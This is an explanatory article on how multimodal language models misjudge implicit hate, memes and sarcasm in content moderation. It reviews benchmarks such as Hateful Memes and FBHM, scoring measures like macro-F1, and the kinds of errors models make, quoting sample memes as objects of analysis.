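# How multimodal language models misread implicit intent and social context in content moderation

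## What the models are asked to judge and how they are scored

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Platforms have automated parts of this for years, first with lists of banned words and later with classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories. They are now turning to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Versions that also take images, and sometimes video, are called multimodal models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to rely more on AI and less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

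Some violations are explicit, such as a photograph of a corpse, a slur, or a threat that names someone, but others depend on context. The meaning of a joke, for example, may depend on the picture beside it, an old stereotype, or who is telling it. A model can transcribe every word and identify every object in such a post without understanding what the post means.

### What goes in and what comes out

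Older moderation classifiers are not given the rule they enforce. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are usually built. Staff write guidelines, annotators label posts by those guidelines, and engineers train the classifier on the labelled posts. The classifier learns whatever patterns separate the posts labelled as violations from the rest. If the platform then changes the rule, the old labels no longer match it, and relabelling everything is often impractical.

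The social network Bluesky still works partly this way. It sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns scores for 128 classes, and uses fixed thresholds to turn some of those scores into labels (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). An image gets the self-harm label at a score of 0.96 but not at 0.95. Bluesky has no thresholds for rudeness, intolerance or threats, and human moderators apply those labels.

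A multimodal model, by contrast, receives the written policy in its prompt, the text sent with each request. Majumdar and colleagues told each model to act as an expert moderator and gave it Bluesky's community guidelines, a definition of each label, notes on scope and exceptions, and then the text and images of one post. The model returned a single label and a confidence score from 1 to 5. On a follow-up request, it returned an explanation of two or three sentences with word-for-word quotations from the policy. In this form, Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, and Meta's is more than 26,000.

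A caption reaches the model as text, but a meme's words are usually part of the picture, so the model must first read them off the image. Some systems also provide information about the account. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example prompt with the user's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Research test sets rarely include such information. Brook and Markov (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* that most consist of isolated posts.

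Putting the policy in the prompt makes it easy to change, but the results then depend heavily on its wording. When Majumdar and colleagues supplied only the label definitions, their models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. With detailed rules, the models flagged posts roughly half as often. Palla and colleagues warn that even switching from paragraphs to bullet points may alter a model's answers.

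Some of these moderators are small, specialised models. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present one from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It takes text, one image and a custom policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe", optionally with the violated categories and brief reasoning. It answers in under a tenth of a second without the reasoning, and adding the reasoning did not consistently improve its verdicts. Singh and colleagues designed the model mainly to screen the inputs and outputs of AI applications, and skill at that may not carry over to social media. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, another specialised safety model, did worse on Bluesky posts than the general-purpose model Llama 4 Scout, even with Bluesky's own policy in its prompt.

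Majumdar and colleagues' prompt also tells the model to consider cultural context, nuance and intent when it separates hate speech from satire or harsh criticism. This advice is sound but leaves open how the model should follow it.

### Implicit hate

Most of the hardest cases are implicit hate, which *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or circumlocution, that disparages a protected group or one of its members, or conveys prejudice about them. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Indirect wording lets the writer deny the meaning later and gives keyword filters nothing to match.

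To study it, the team gathered tweets that prominent American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017, filtered out the openly abusive ones, and sorted the remaining, implicitly hateful tweets into six types. Three types were scarce, so the team added more examples of them before releasing the data. The table gives each type's share before and after this addition. A little over 1% of the examples fitted none of the six types.

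| Type | How the attack works | Share as collected | Share as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victim of racism | 35.0% | 24.2% |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunts the in-group's unity and power, or praises hate groups and their ideologies | 28.3% | 20.0% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime, terrorism or some other bad trait, or denies historical crimes against it | 24.8% | 17.9% |
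| Inferiority language | Implies that one group is worth less than another | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Threats and intimidation | Hints at the loss of rights, opportunities or safety | 1.4% | 10.5% |

"Incitement" is broader here than in ordinary usage, since a tweet can fall under it without calling on anyone to do anything. Tweets in the irony class may state little of their meaning outright. One reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which in the context of a hate group insinuates that the company hires only foreigners or, more precisely, only people who are not white.

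People find these distinctions difficult too. Crowd workers agreed on the type less than 30% of the time. ElSherief and colleagues then trained three research assistants over several sessions, and the assistants' agreement was 0.61 and later 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a model's answer can differ from the label on such a tweet without being wrong.

The six types are based only on text from the accounts of committed extremists, but they carry over to memes reasonably well. Brook and Markov argue that the problems of judging memes and judging text overlap, because a meme's words may look harmless without the picture, much as a tweet may look harmless without the background.

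### The steps of a correct judgment

Suppose many people from Ruritania, an invented country, have moved to a town. A resident posts a photograph of a clock tower with the words "Setting my watch by our new neighbours". To judge this post correctly, a model has to do five things.

1. Read the text. Taken alone, the sentence is a compliment to somebody's punctuality.
2. Recognise the image. "A clock tower" is true but of no use. The tower stands in the capital of Ruritania.
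3. Supply the missing fact. The clock has run hours late for decades, and an old joke holds that Ruritanians do the same. The post contains neither piece of information.
4. Infer the intent. The compliment is sarcastic, and its point is that Ruritanian immigrants are unreliable.
5. Apply the rule. If the policy forbids demeaning generalisations about people of a given national origin, the post breaks it. If the policy forbids only threats and calls for exclusion, the post may stay up.

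The steps are in this order partly for convenience. Someone who knows the joke will recognise the tower sooner, and knowing who the speaker is may completely change the intent a reader infers, since a Ruritanian could post the same meme to tease her own cousins. Separating the steps still helps because they need different remedies. An encyclopedia entry about the clock would correct a model that lacks the fact, but would do little for one that has the fact and misses the sarcasm.

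Researchers have begun to score the steps separately. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, and checked each explanation for the visible content, the characters' identities, the background knowledge and the reasoning that connects them. Every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, covered the visible content more reliably than the background knowledge. The gap was 22.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model. The memes centre on anime, comics, games and related online cultures, and the models did not have to apply a moderation rule, so the results are evidence about interpretation in general.

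Models can also misread memes that require no outside knowledge. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on such memes, made for the study, and graded their reasoning. The models described the picture and the words adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but identified why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt. Given plain instructions, GPT-5.5 reached much better verdicts than any of the six, though Saha and colleagues did not grade its reasoning in this way. The last two steps can also fail together. *ExPO-HM* (2025) describes a meme about intellectual disability on which versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, neither inferred the stereotype nor connected it to the protected group in the policy manual.

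A model can also reach the correct verdict despite failing a step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the justifications of four older models (LLaVA-7B, Qwen-VL, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) and finds correct labels that rest on flawed reasoning, as well as oversensitivity to particular words. A model that flagged the clock tower example because it treats any mention of immigrants as suspect would be scored as correct, but it would also flag a post about a welcome party for the same neighbours.

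### Scoring the verdicts

Most published results nevertheless score the verdict alone. A false positive, harmless content that the model flags as violating, may suppress a joke or a person's account of abuse she has suffered. A false negative, violating content that the model misses, leaves an attack in public view. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not distinguish between these errors, so a model can score well on it and still moderate poorly.

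*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which two-thirds of the memes are hateful. On a test set of 4,500 memes with that proportion, a program that always answers "hateful" would be right about 3,000 of them, an accuracy of 66.7%.

The usual remedy is a measure called macro-F1. It starts from two quantities. Precision is the share of the posts a model puts in a class that really belong there, and recall is the share of the posts belonging to the class that the model finds. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, and it is high only when both are high. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives a form that is easy to compute by hand:

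F1 for a class = 2 × (posts correctly put in the class) ÷ (posts the model put in the class + posts that belong in it)

For the "hateful" class, the program that always answers "hateful" gets 2 × 3,000 ÷ (4,500 + 3,000), which is 0.80. For the "not hateful" class it gets 0, because it never puts anything there. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, so the program ends up with 0.40. A coin flip on the same memes would score about 0.49, despite an accuracy of only 50%. (Papers often multiply these scores by 100 and print 40 or 49.)

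*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One is the formula given above. The other averages precision and recall across the classes before combining them, which can give a heavily biased classifier an inflated score and even change the ranking of systems. The paper recommends the formula given above and asks researchers to state which one they use.

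Scores depend on the test set, whichever formula is used. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. On such a sample, a program that always answers "safe" is 97.3% accurate. They therefore report F1 for the unsafe class alone. Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22 because it caught only about an eighth of the unsafe posts, although its few flags were all correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.41, with a precision of 0.31, so the annotators considered roughly seven in ten of the posts it flagged safe.

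The same two models each scored 0.92 on a second sample, made up of posts that Bluesky had already labelled. That is barely better than the 0.91 from flagging every post, because 83.7% of the posts were unsafe. All of these figures cover nudity and gore as well as hate, and the researchers annotated the posts themselves rather than using professional moderators. The figures are weak evidence about implicit hate in particular, but they show how much one model's score can change with the mix of posts.

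The two standard English test sets are Hateful Memes (2020) and MAMI, a 2022 collection of misogynous memes. Each has 1,000 test memes, about half of them hateful or, in MAMI, misogynous. If a model caught 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, about 90% of its flags would be correct on an even split, but only about 20% would be correct where 2.7% of posts are hateful. A good score on a balanced set is therefore evidence that a model can tell hateful memes from harmless ones, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a platform.

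A score on hate speech in general also tells us little about implicit hate unless the researchers tested for it, and often they have not. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. These percentages measure what researchers chose to examine, not how well any model performs, and the review does not cover the models of 2026. Only six of the studies, all from 2024 or 2025, combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, the most direct way to supply a missing fact.

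## Hateful meaning that arises from image and text together

"Love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the sentence printed across the photograph is an insult. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with this example and a second one, in which "look how many people love you" appears over a tumbleweed. Neither meme is hate speech, because neither attacks a protected group. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, thought it distasteful to display real examples.

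The skunk picture shows what sort of smell the sentence means, while the tumbleweed picture contradicts its sentence, so the viewer concludes that nobody loves the person addressed. In other memes, the picture determines the sense of an ambiguous word. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a real meme that depends on the word "blast". The word means a good time when it appears with a picture of friends dancing at a party, but with a photograph of a man in traditional dress it means an explosion, and the meme becomes a racist stereotype.

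Sometimes the picture only shows whom the joke is about. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, describe a meme with the text "i'm down.. with that" and a person making a cheerful gesture. The meme is apparently a pun on Down syndrome, which no reader could guess from the words alone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described the gesture and the phrase but found no connection between them, and put the probability of hate at zero.

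A platform that uses separate classifiers for images and text, and flags a post when either score is high, would probably allow all of these memes.

### Near-copies without the hate

Kiela and colleagues built the Hateful Memes dataset so that a model would have to combine image and text. For each hateful meme, they looked for benign confounders, near-copies in which one small change removes the hate. In the skunk example, replacing the skunk with a photograph of roses turns the sentence back into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns the insult into a fact about skunks. A classifier given only the text receives the same input for the insult and the compliment, so it must misjudge one of them. Similarly, the insult and the fact are identical to a classifier given only the image.

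The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed duplicates, images that were not memes, and memes that broke other rules, such as those against nudity or calls to violence. They also removed memes containing slurs, which they considered hateful regardless of the image. Annotators then rebuilt the remaining memes on licensed stock photographs, rated them for hate, and made the near-copies. This took an average of 27 minutes for each of the 10,000 finished memes.

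In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when their words and picture are combined, and 10% are hateful in their words or picture alone. Another 40% are near-copies, half with a new picture and half with new words. The last 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

This design penalizes shortcuts but does not rule them out. A program that read only the words, and had learned exactly which captions belong to hateful memes, would misjudge one meme in every pair that shares a caption. The near-copies with a new picture make up 20% of the set, so the program could score about 80%. In practice, the text-only model that Kiela and colleagues trained reached only 62.8%, and their picture-only models stayed near 52.5%. Still, a score in the seventies does not by itself prove that a model combines words and picture.

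### From 2020 to GPT-4o

When the dataset appeared, trained, non-expert annotators agreed with the final labels on 84.7% of the test memes. The best of the first models, a version of Visual BERT pretrained on captioned photographs, reached 69.47%, though some later papers, including Van and Wu's, list the same model at 64.73%. These figures are now out of date, and the human figure was never an upper limit on model performance, since it measures how often one group of annotators agreed with another.

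Facebook also ran a competition on the dataset, using a different measure called AUROC. This is the percentage chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful meme a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) reports scores of 82.65 for people, 75.44 for the best of the first models, and 84.50 for the competition's winner. These scores don't show that a machine overtook people within a year, because the winner's score comes from a second test set and the other two come from the first. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the second set also contained new near-copies that the organisers chose because Visual BERT got them wrong.

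*Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), which describes the winning entry, gives a further reason for caution about it. The paper reports that certain rules could almost determine the labels of part of the test set, and that adding those memes to the training data greatly improved the results. This was legitimate in a competition, but a platform cannot do the same because real posts do not come with near-copies.

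*Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that when annotators made the near-copies, they turned most of the hateful memes harmless by describing the image, as in the sentence about skunks. A model trained on the set could therefore learn that plain descriptions are harmless, and classify many memes correctly without understanding the jokes.

Newer models do not need training on the set. Van and Wu gave GPT-4o a definition of hate speech and told it that a picture and a text can be hateful together even when neither is hateful alone. It scored 75.5% on the first test set and 76.85% on the second. Only the first score is comparable with the human score of 84.7%, which is about nine points higher.

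Van and Wu then asked GPT-4o where the hate was in the 490 hateful memes of the first test set. By the dataset's design, about four in five of these, or roughly 390, should be hateful only when image and text are combined. GPT-4o put 141 in that class and located the hate in the text alone in 280. It may have attributed to the text a meaning that came from the picture. Or many of the captions may be nastier on their own than the annotators thought, in which case the dataset tests combined reading less than its makers intended. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, but either is a reason not to treat a score on Hateful Memes as a pure measure of combined reading.

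### FBHM and its controlled variants

Collections of real-world memes also make it hard to tell why a model does badly on memes about one group. The group may be the cause, or the memes about that group may happen to use harder jokes. Bhaskar and colleagues released FBHM (Functionality Based Hateful Memes) in May 2026 to try to separate these two causes. A "functionality" is roughly a rhetorical device.

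The researchers spent about a month studying current memes, wrote a 40-page guide, and collected around 800 candidate templates. Four of the researchers then unanimously chose 500 as base memes, which cover 25 devices. Each base meme has ten versions, one per target group, for a total of 5,000 memes. The groups are Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes with an agreement of 0.84, considerably higher than the agreement on types of implicit hate in *Latent Hatred*.

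The 25 devices fall into five families. The first covers types of picture and visual format, and the second covers disguised or distorted wording. The third uses the layout of the meme, such as a technical diagram used as a metaphor for a group of people. The fourth depends on inference, as when a hateful message is put in friendly words. The fifth contains only harmless memes, including counterspeech (replies that condemn or mock hatred) and ironic praise, to catch models that flag too much.

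Bhaskar and colleagues held back 500 of the memes for training experiments and tested models on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful. Each model received the image, the extracted text and a definition of hate taken almost word for word from Hateful Memes, and had to answer with one of two labels. The table gives the zero-shot results, where the models saw no examples first. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B are small open models, and the other two are smaller versions of commercial OpenAI models.

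| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Accuracy on FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes flagged | Harmless FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.33 | 45.99 | 54.78% | 71% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.88 | 46.84 | 56.69% | 75% | 80% |
| Pixtral-12B | 58.74 | 41.53 | 65.38% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.97 | 52.39 | 56.62% | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62 | 50.23 | 58.38% | 74% | 73% |

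The first three columns of figures are Bhaskar and colleagues' own. The last two follow from them by arithmetic, because only one combination of right and wrong verdicts on 3,000 hateful and 1,500 harmless memes yields a given accuracy and macro-F1. (This assumes that every answer counted as one of the two labels.)

Pixtral has the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest macro-F1 on FBHM. Its scores are very close to those of a program that always answers "hateful", which gets 66.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 40.0. Pixtral's scores imply that it labeled only about 126 of the 4,500 memes harmless, and that about 34 of those labels were correct.

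The other models are less extreme. A useful moderator flags hateful memes much more often than harmless ones, but the last two columns show that GPT-5-mini flagged both at practically the same rate, and Qwen3 and InternVL flagged the harmless memes slightly more often. Macro-F1 doesn't show this. Bhaskar and colleagues reasonably call these results near-random, but the errors are lopsided. GPT-5-mini raised about 1,100 false alarms and missed about 780 hateful memes, although the set contains twice as many hateful memes as harmless ones.

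A more lenient prompt would certainly reduce the models' false alarms on FBHM, but it would probably also make them miss more hateful memes. Palaskar et al. (2026), in *VLSU*, gave more lenient instructions to Gemini-1.5, an older Google model, on a different set of image-and-text inputs. Its over-blocking of borderline content fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusals of truly unsafe content also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. Because GPT-5-mini barely separates the two kinds of meme, a more lenient prompt might just replace its false alarms with missed hateful memes.

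Over-flagging is also not a general trait of multimodal models. On a balanced set of memes, the older models in *Beyond Accuracy* missed hateful memes more often than they flagged harmless ones. Qwen2-7B found only 34% of the hateful memes but correctly passed 86% of the harmless ones, and GPT-4o-mini found 51% and passed 77%. The difference is probably due to FBHM's harmless memes, many of which put the name of a group right next to words associated with hate.

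### Which memes the models got wrong

Bhaskar and colleagues used software that groups similar memes to find patterns in the mistakes of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 that had 32 labelled examples in its prompt.

Inverted rhetoric stands out among the hateful memes that the models missed. One template pairs a statement that we must not be against a certain group with the claim that today is "opposite day". Another praises the viewer for not being like those people who hate the group, which the dataset treats as a disguised attack. This second template is the largest cluster of misses listed for GPT-5-mini, with 44 memes. Qwen3 also missed a cluster of 21 memes in which a doctor diagnoses a patient as suffering from a lack of abuse towards the group. The hateful meaning comes from what the doctor prescribes, while the hospital setting and caring tone are pleasant.

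Some misses came from text that hid the group's identity or an insult in numbers or mathematical notation. These cases are hard because the text must be decoded, and the picture has little to do with it.

For all three models, distorted lettering was the most common problem among the harmless memes they flagged. A typical example puts a group's name in a silly phrase about a lazy Sunday, written in jumbled capitals and small letters. Bhaskar and colleagues think that the distortion garbles the friendly part of the text but leaves the group's name readable, so the name alone triggers the flag. This may be right for some of the memes, but people online often use jumbled capitals to mock somebody, and a model that reads the text correctly may take the lettering as ridicule. Running the same memes with clean lettering would help distinguish the two explanations.

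The models also flagged counterspeech, including memes that mock people who hate a group. These memes contain both the word "hate" and the group's name, as many attacks do. The models made similar mistakes with ironic praise. One template says, after a mild profanity, that the group never disappoints, and Qwen3 flagged 17 memes in that cluster.

These clusters are useful examples, but they do not explain most of the errors. The six listed for GPT-5-mini contain 215 memes, while the model made almost 1,900 mistakes in the zero-shot test.

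Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible. GPT-5-mini missed 42 memes in a cluster about women who go shopping and come home with yet another tote bag. The dataset labels this gender stereotype hateful, but it does not seem to fit the prompt's definition of hate, which covers violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion. GPT-4.1-mini flagged a cluster of 35 memes that tell various groups, in misspelled words, to "go back". The dataset labels these harmless. Perhaps the pictures make the meaning innocent, but a moderator could reasonably flag a meme with those words.

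Bhaskar and colleagues later had an independent researcher review 200 of the test memes. The researcher agreed with 188 labels, called eight borderline, and rejected four. This is reassuring about the labels overall, but less so about the disputed templates, because each template's label is repeated ten times.

### Do the models rely on shortcuts?

Bhaskar and colleagues say the drop between Hateful Memes and FBHM proves that existing models learn spurious rules of thumb specific to a dataset, such as associations with particular target groups, instead of deep reasoning.

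Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on the 8,500 training memes in Hateful Memes raised its macro-F1 on that set from 68.33 to 74.05, but the gain did not carry over to FBHM, where the score went from 45.99 to 45.53.

Sharma and Patil (2026) also found poor transfer in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*. They trained four specialised meme classifiers on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ people, and tested them on Hateful Memes. The classifiers got between 55% and 61% of the verdicts right, where guessing would get about half. On PrideMM itself, the same four designs or close variants score in the mid-seventies. These systems are much smaller than the multimodal models in FBHM, and the change of topic explains some of the loss. But the result fits the idea that a classifier trained on one collection of memes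 learns more about that collection than about hate.

However, the models without any fine-tuning fail on FBHM just as badly. If fine-tuning on the older sets had taught Qwen3 bad habits, the original model should do better, but it does not. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini were not fine-tuned on these sets either, and both fall to about 50. Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation could still hold if the models saw Hateful Memes, which has been public since 2020, in their general training data. But the paper does not test for this, so the drop does not prove the explanation.

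The two datasets also differ in ways other than FBHM's new devices. FBHM has new templates, a different team of annotators with different ideas about what is hateful, a higher share of hateful memes, and harmless memes designed to be harder, any of which could lower a score. One of the paper's own results suggests that the labelling conventions matter. A small adjustment to Qwen3's internal states, learned from only 50 base memes, raised its score on FBHM from 45.99 to 72.78. The model could probably already make many of the distinctions, and the adjustment fitted its output to FBHM's labelling conventions, since 50 memes seem unlikely to have taught it to understand irony.

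FBHM cannot show whether a model combines picture and words. In Hateful Memes, the near-copies change one element, and the correct answer changes with it. FBHM changes the target group instead, and the label counts suggest that the correct answer stays the same for all ten versions. Its harmless memes are separate templates. This is a good way to find out whether a model treats groups differently, but the overall score would not reveal whether a model ignored the picture completely.

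Even the comparison between groups is not fully controlled. Bhaskar and colleagues say that they change only the target, but the shopping joke also changes the item bought, which is a tote bag for the women and a gaming mouse for the men.

The ten versions of each base meme share a picture, a structure and most of their words, so a model that misreads one will often misread the rest. If a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the 4,500 verdicts would carry no more information than 450. GPT-5-mini's accuracy would then have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 4,500 independent memes. The actual margin is presumably somewhere in between. GPT-5-mini's 23-point drop in macro-F1 from Hateful Memes to FBHM is too large to be noise on either calculation. But its lead of under two points in accuracy over GPT-4.1-mini is very weak evidence of a real difference,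 and scores for a single device are even less reliable because they rest on an average of 18 base memes.

### Seeing the parts and missing the whole

A better test of whether a model combines image and text would make one small change that flips the correct answer, then check separately whether the model noticed the change. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi et al., 2026) does this for everyday safety questions, not memes. Each item combines a harmless picture with a harmless question. For example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is a safe question about a cliff edge, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes it dangerous. In 60 other pairs, the question stays the same and a small part of the picture changes, such as a traffic light turning red or a crack appearing in a helmet.

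For these 60 pairs, the researchers also asked a factual question about the detail, such as whether the light is red. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) answered it correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for both pictures in only 15 to 28. Altogether, the models judged 78 dangerous pictures to be safe, and in 61 of those cases they had correctly identified the dangerous detail.

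The researchers then looked inside the models to find where they failed. These models process the picture first and then the question, passing information from the picture to the question. In the failed cases, the part that represents the picture contained the information about the hazard, but too little of it reached the part that represents the words. When the researchers artificially strengthened this connection, the models caught 32 of 59 hazards they had previously missed.

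Saha and colleagues found that models can recognize the parts of a meme and still miss its point. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that Qwen2-7B gave a perfect literal account of a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed its cruel point entirely. The red light example shows the same outward pattern, although it is very different from a racist pun, and nobody has shown that the two failures occur at the same point inside a model. The pattern suggests that models are weak at combining the parts, which is a simpler explanation than a set of bad habits learned from one dataset. It also suggests that better image or text recognition would do little for such memes.

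It is much less clear how far the weakness persists in the strongest current models. Bhaskar and colleagues tested only small models, and GPT-5-mini dates from 2025. Sharma and Patil tested larger and newer models on 354 memes about COVID-19 from the HarMeme dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78.8% accuracy, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%, while a small classifier they had trained for the task reached 88.0%. They conclude that general models have not solved the problem.

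Their prompt gives some reason to doubt this. It defined harmful content as anything "that causes harm or has the potential to cause harm" and required a single-digit answer. With a definition that loose, a model can understand a meme and still disagree with the annotators about whether mocking a politician's handling of the pandemic is harmful. Unlike the trained classifier, which had seen thousands of the annotators' decisions, the general models had seen none. GPT-5.5's much better verdicts on Saha and colleagues' memes are another reason to doubt that its HarMeme score reflects a failure to combine picture and words.

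## Sarcasm, irony and dark humour

A sarcastic remark means something different from what it literally says, usually in order to mock. In social media posts, the mismatch is often between the caption and the picture. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "what a perfect day" beside a photograph of a traffic jam in a downpour.

Looking for a mismatch between words and picture is not enough to detect all sarcasm. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a post with a picture of a cup and the text "no jesus on this easter cup ?!?! time to throw a fit!" The picture fits the words. The writer is presumably mocking people who get angry about such cups, and a reader has to know that these people exist to see the joke.

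A moderator who reads sarcasm literally can mistake a sarcastic attack for praise and leave it up, as a model would if it took the compliment about the Ruritanian neighbours' punctuality as sincere. The moderator can also mistake satire of bigotry for bigotry and remove it. People who mock racists often imitate them, so a satirical post may contain the same stereotypes and group names as a sincere one. The small models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested on FBHM made both errors. Making a model stricter or more lenient would only reduce one error by increasing the other.

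A model may also misclassify sincere posts as sarcastic. It might then label a compliment as an insult, or hatred as a harmless joke.

Most research on sarcasm asks a simpler question than a moderator does, which is whether a post is sarcastic at all.

### Four models on 2,409 Twitter posts

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Understand Multimodal Sarcasm?* (Wang, Zhang and Jing, 2025) tested whether four models could recognise sarcasm without task-specific training or examples. The test set, from the MMSD collection, has 2,409 Twitter posts that each combine text and an image. Annotators had labelled 959 of them sarcastic and 1,450 not. Three of the models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP, are open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. The fourth was GPT-4o-mini, although the results list it as GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model.

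LLaVA scored 41.1% accuracy and an F1 of 57.4, hardly better than a program that labels every post sarcastic. Such a program would be right about 959 of the 2,409 posts, an accuracy of 39.8%, and its F1 for the sarcastic class would be 2 × 959 ÷ (2,409 + 959), or 56.9. MiniGPT (44.2% and 54.5) and InstructBLIP (42.5% and 55.2) were slightly more accurate than LLaVA, but their F1 scores were lower than that program's. GPT-4o-mini did better, with 65.9% and 68.6.

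The four models also had to explain 352 sarcastic posts. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest BLEU-1 score, 5.8 out of 100, and InstructBLIP had the highest, 9.6. BLEU-1 measures how many of the model's words also occur in an explanation written by a person. These scores probably have more to do with the measure than with the models, because the human explanations were only about 15 words long and a longer or differently worded explanation loses points even if it is correct. On METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, GPT-4o-mini scored 25.1 and InstructBLIP 7.9.

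### Adding objects and concepts to the prompt

Wang, Zhang and Jing attribute the poor results to the models' failure to detect enough detail in the pictures and to connect what they detect with related ideas. They propose a remedy that requires no training.

1. An object detector called Fast-RCNN lists the objects in the picture, with attributes such as colour and shape.
2. A program looks up these objects and the words of the post in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday associations. "Hospital" leads to "sickness", for example, and "red" leads to "warning".
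3. The program adds the objects and the associated concepts to the prompt, and the model gives its verdict.

The table shows the scores before and after this change. Wang, Zhang and Jing report the accuracy and F1. The last two columns are calculated from these, assuming F1 refers to the sarcastic class. The reported F1 can't be macro-F1, because macro-F1 is never higher than accuracy on a yes-or-no task.

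| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Sarcastic posts called sarcastic | Other posts called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.1% → 60.3% | 57.4 → 59.4 | over 99% → 73% | 98% → 48% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 44.2% → 50.0% | 54.5 → 56.5 | 84% → 82% | 82% → 71% |
| InstructBLIP | 42.5% → 51.5% | 55.2 → 57.9 | 89% → 84% | 88% → 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% → 75.3% | 68.6 → 72.1 | 94% → 80% | 52% → 28% |

LLaVA's gain of 19 points only brings its accuracy to about what a program would get by answering "not sarcastic" every time (60.2%). LLaVA is still more useful than such a program, which would find no sarcasm. It now finds 73% of the sarcastic posts, but it also flags nearly half of the non-sarcastic ones.

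GPT-4o-mini's improvement is harder to interpret. Its false alarms fell from about 760 posts to about 405, but it also missed around 130 sarcastic posts that it had caught before. A model that simply became less likely to answer "sarcastic" would show the same pattern.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates this reluctance from the ability to tell two things apart. It measures the ability with a number called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

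d′ = z(share of sarcastic posts flagged) − z(share of other posts flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. On an evenly split test, a d′ of 1 corresponds to a maximum accuracy of 69%, and a d′ of 2 to a maximum of 84%. The calculation assumes that a model's internal scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts follow bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation.

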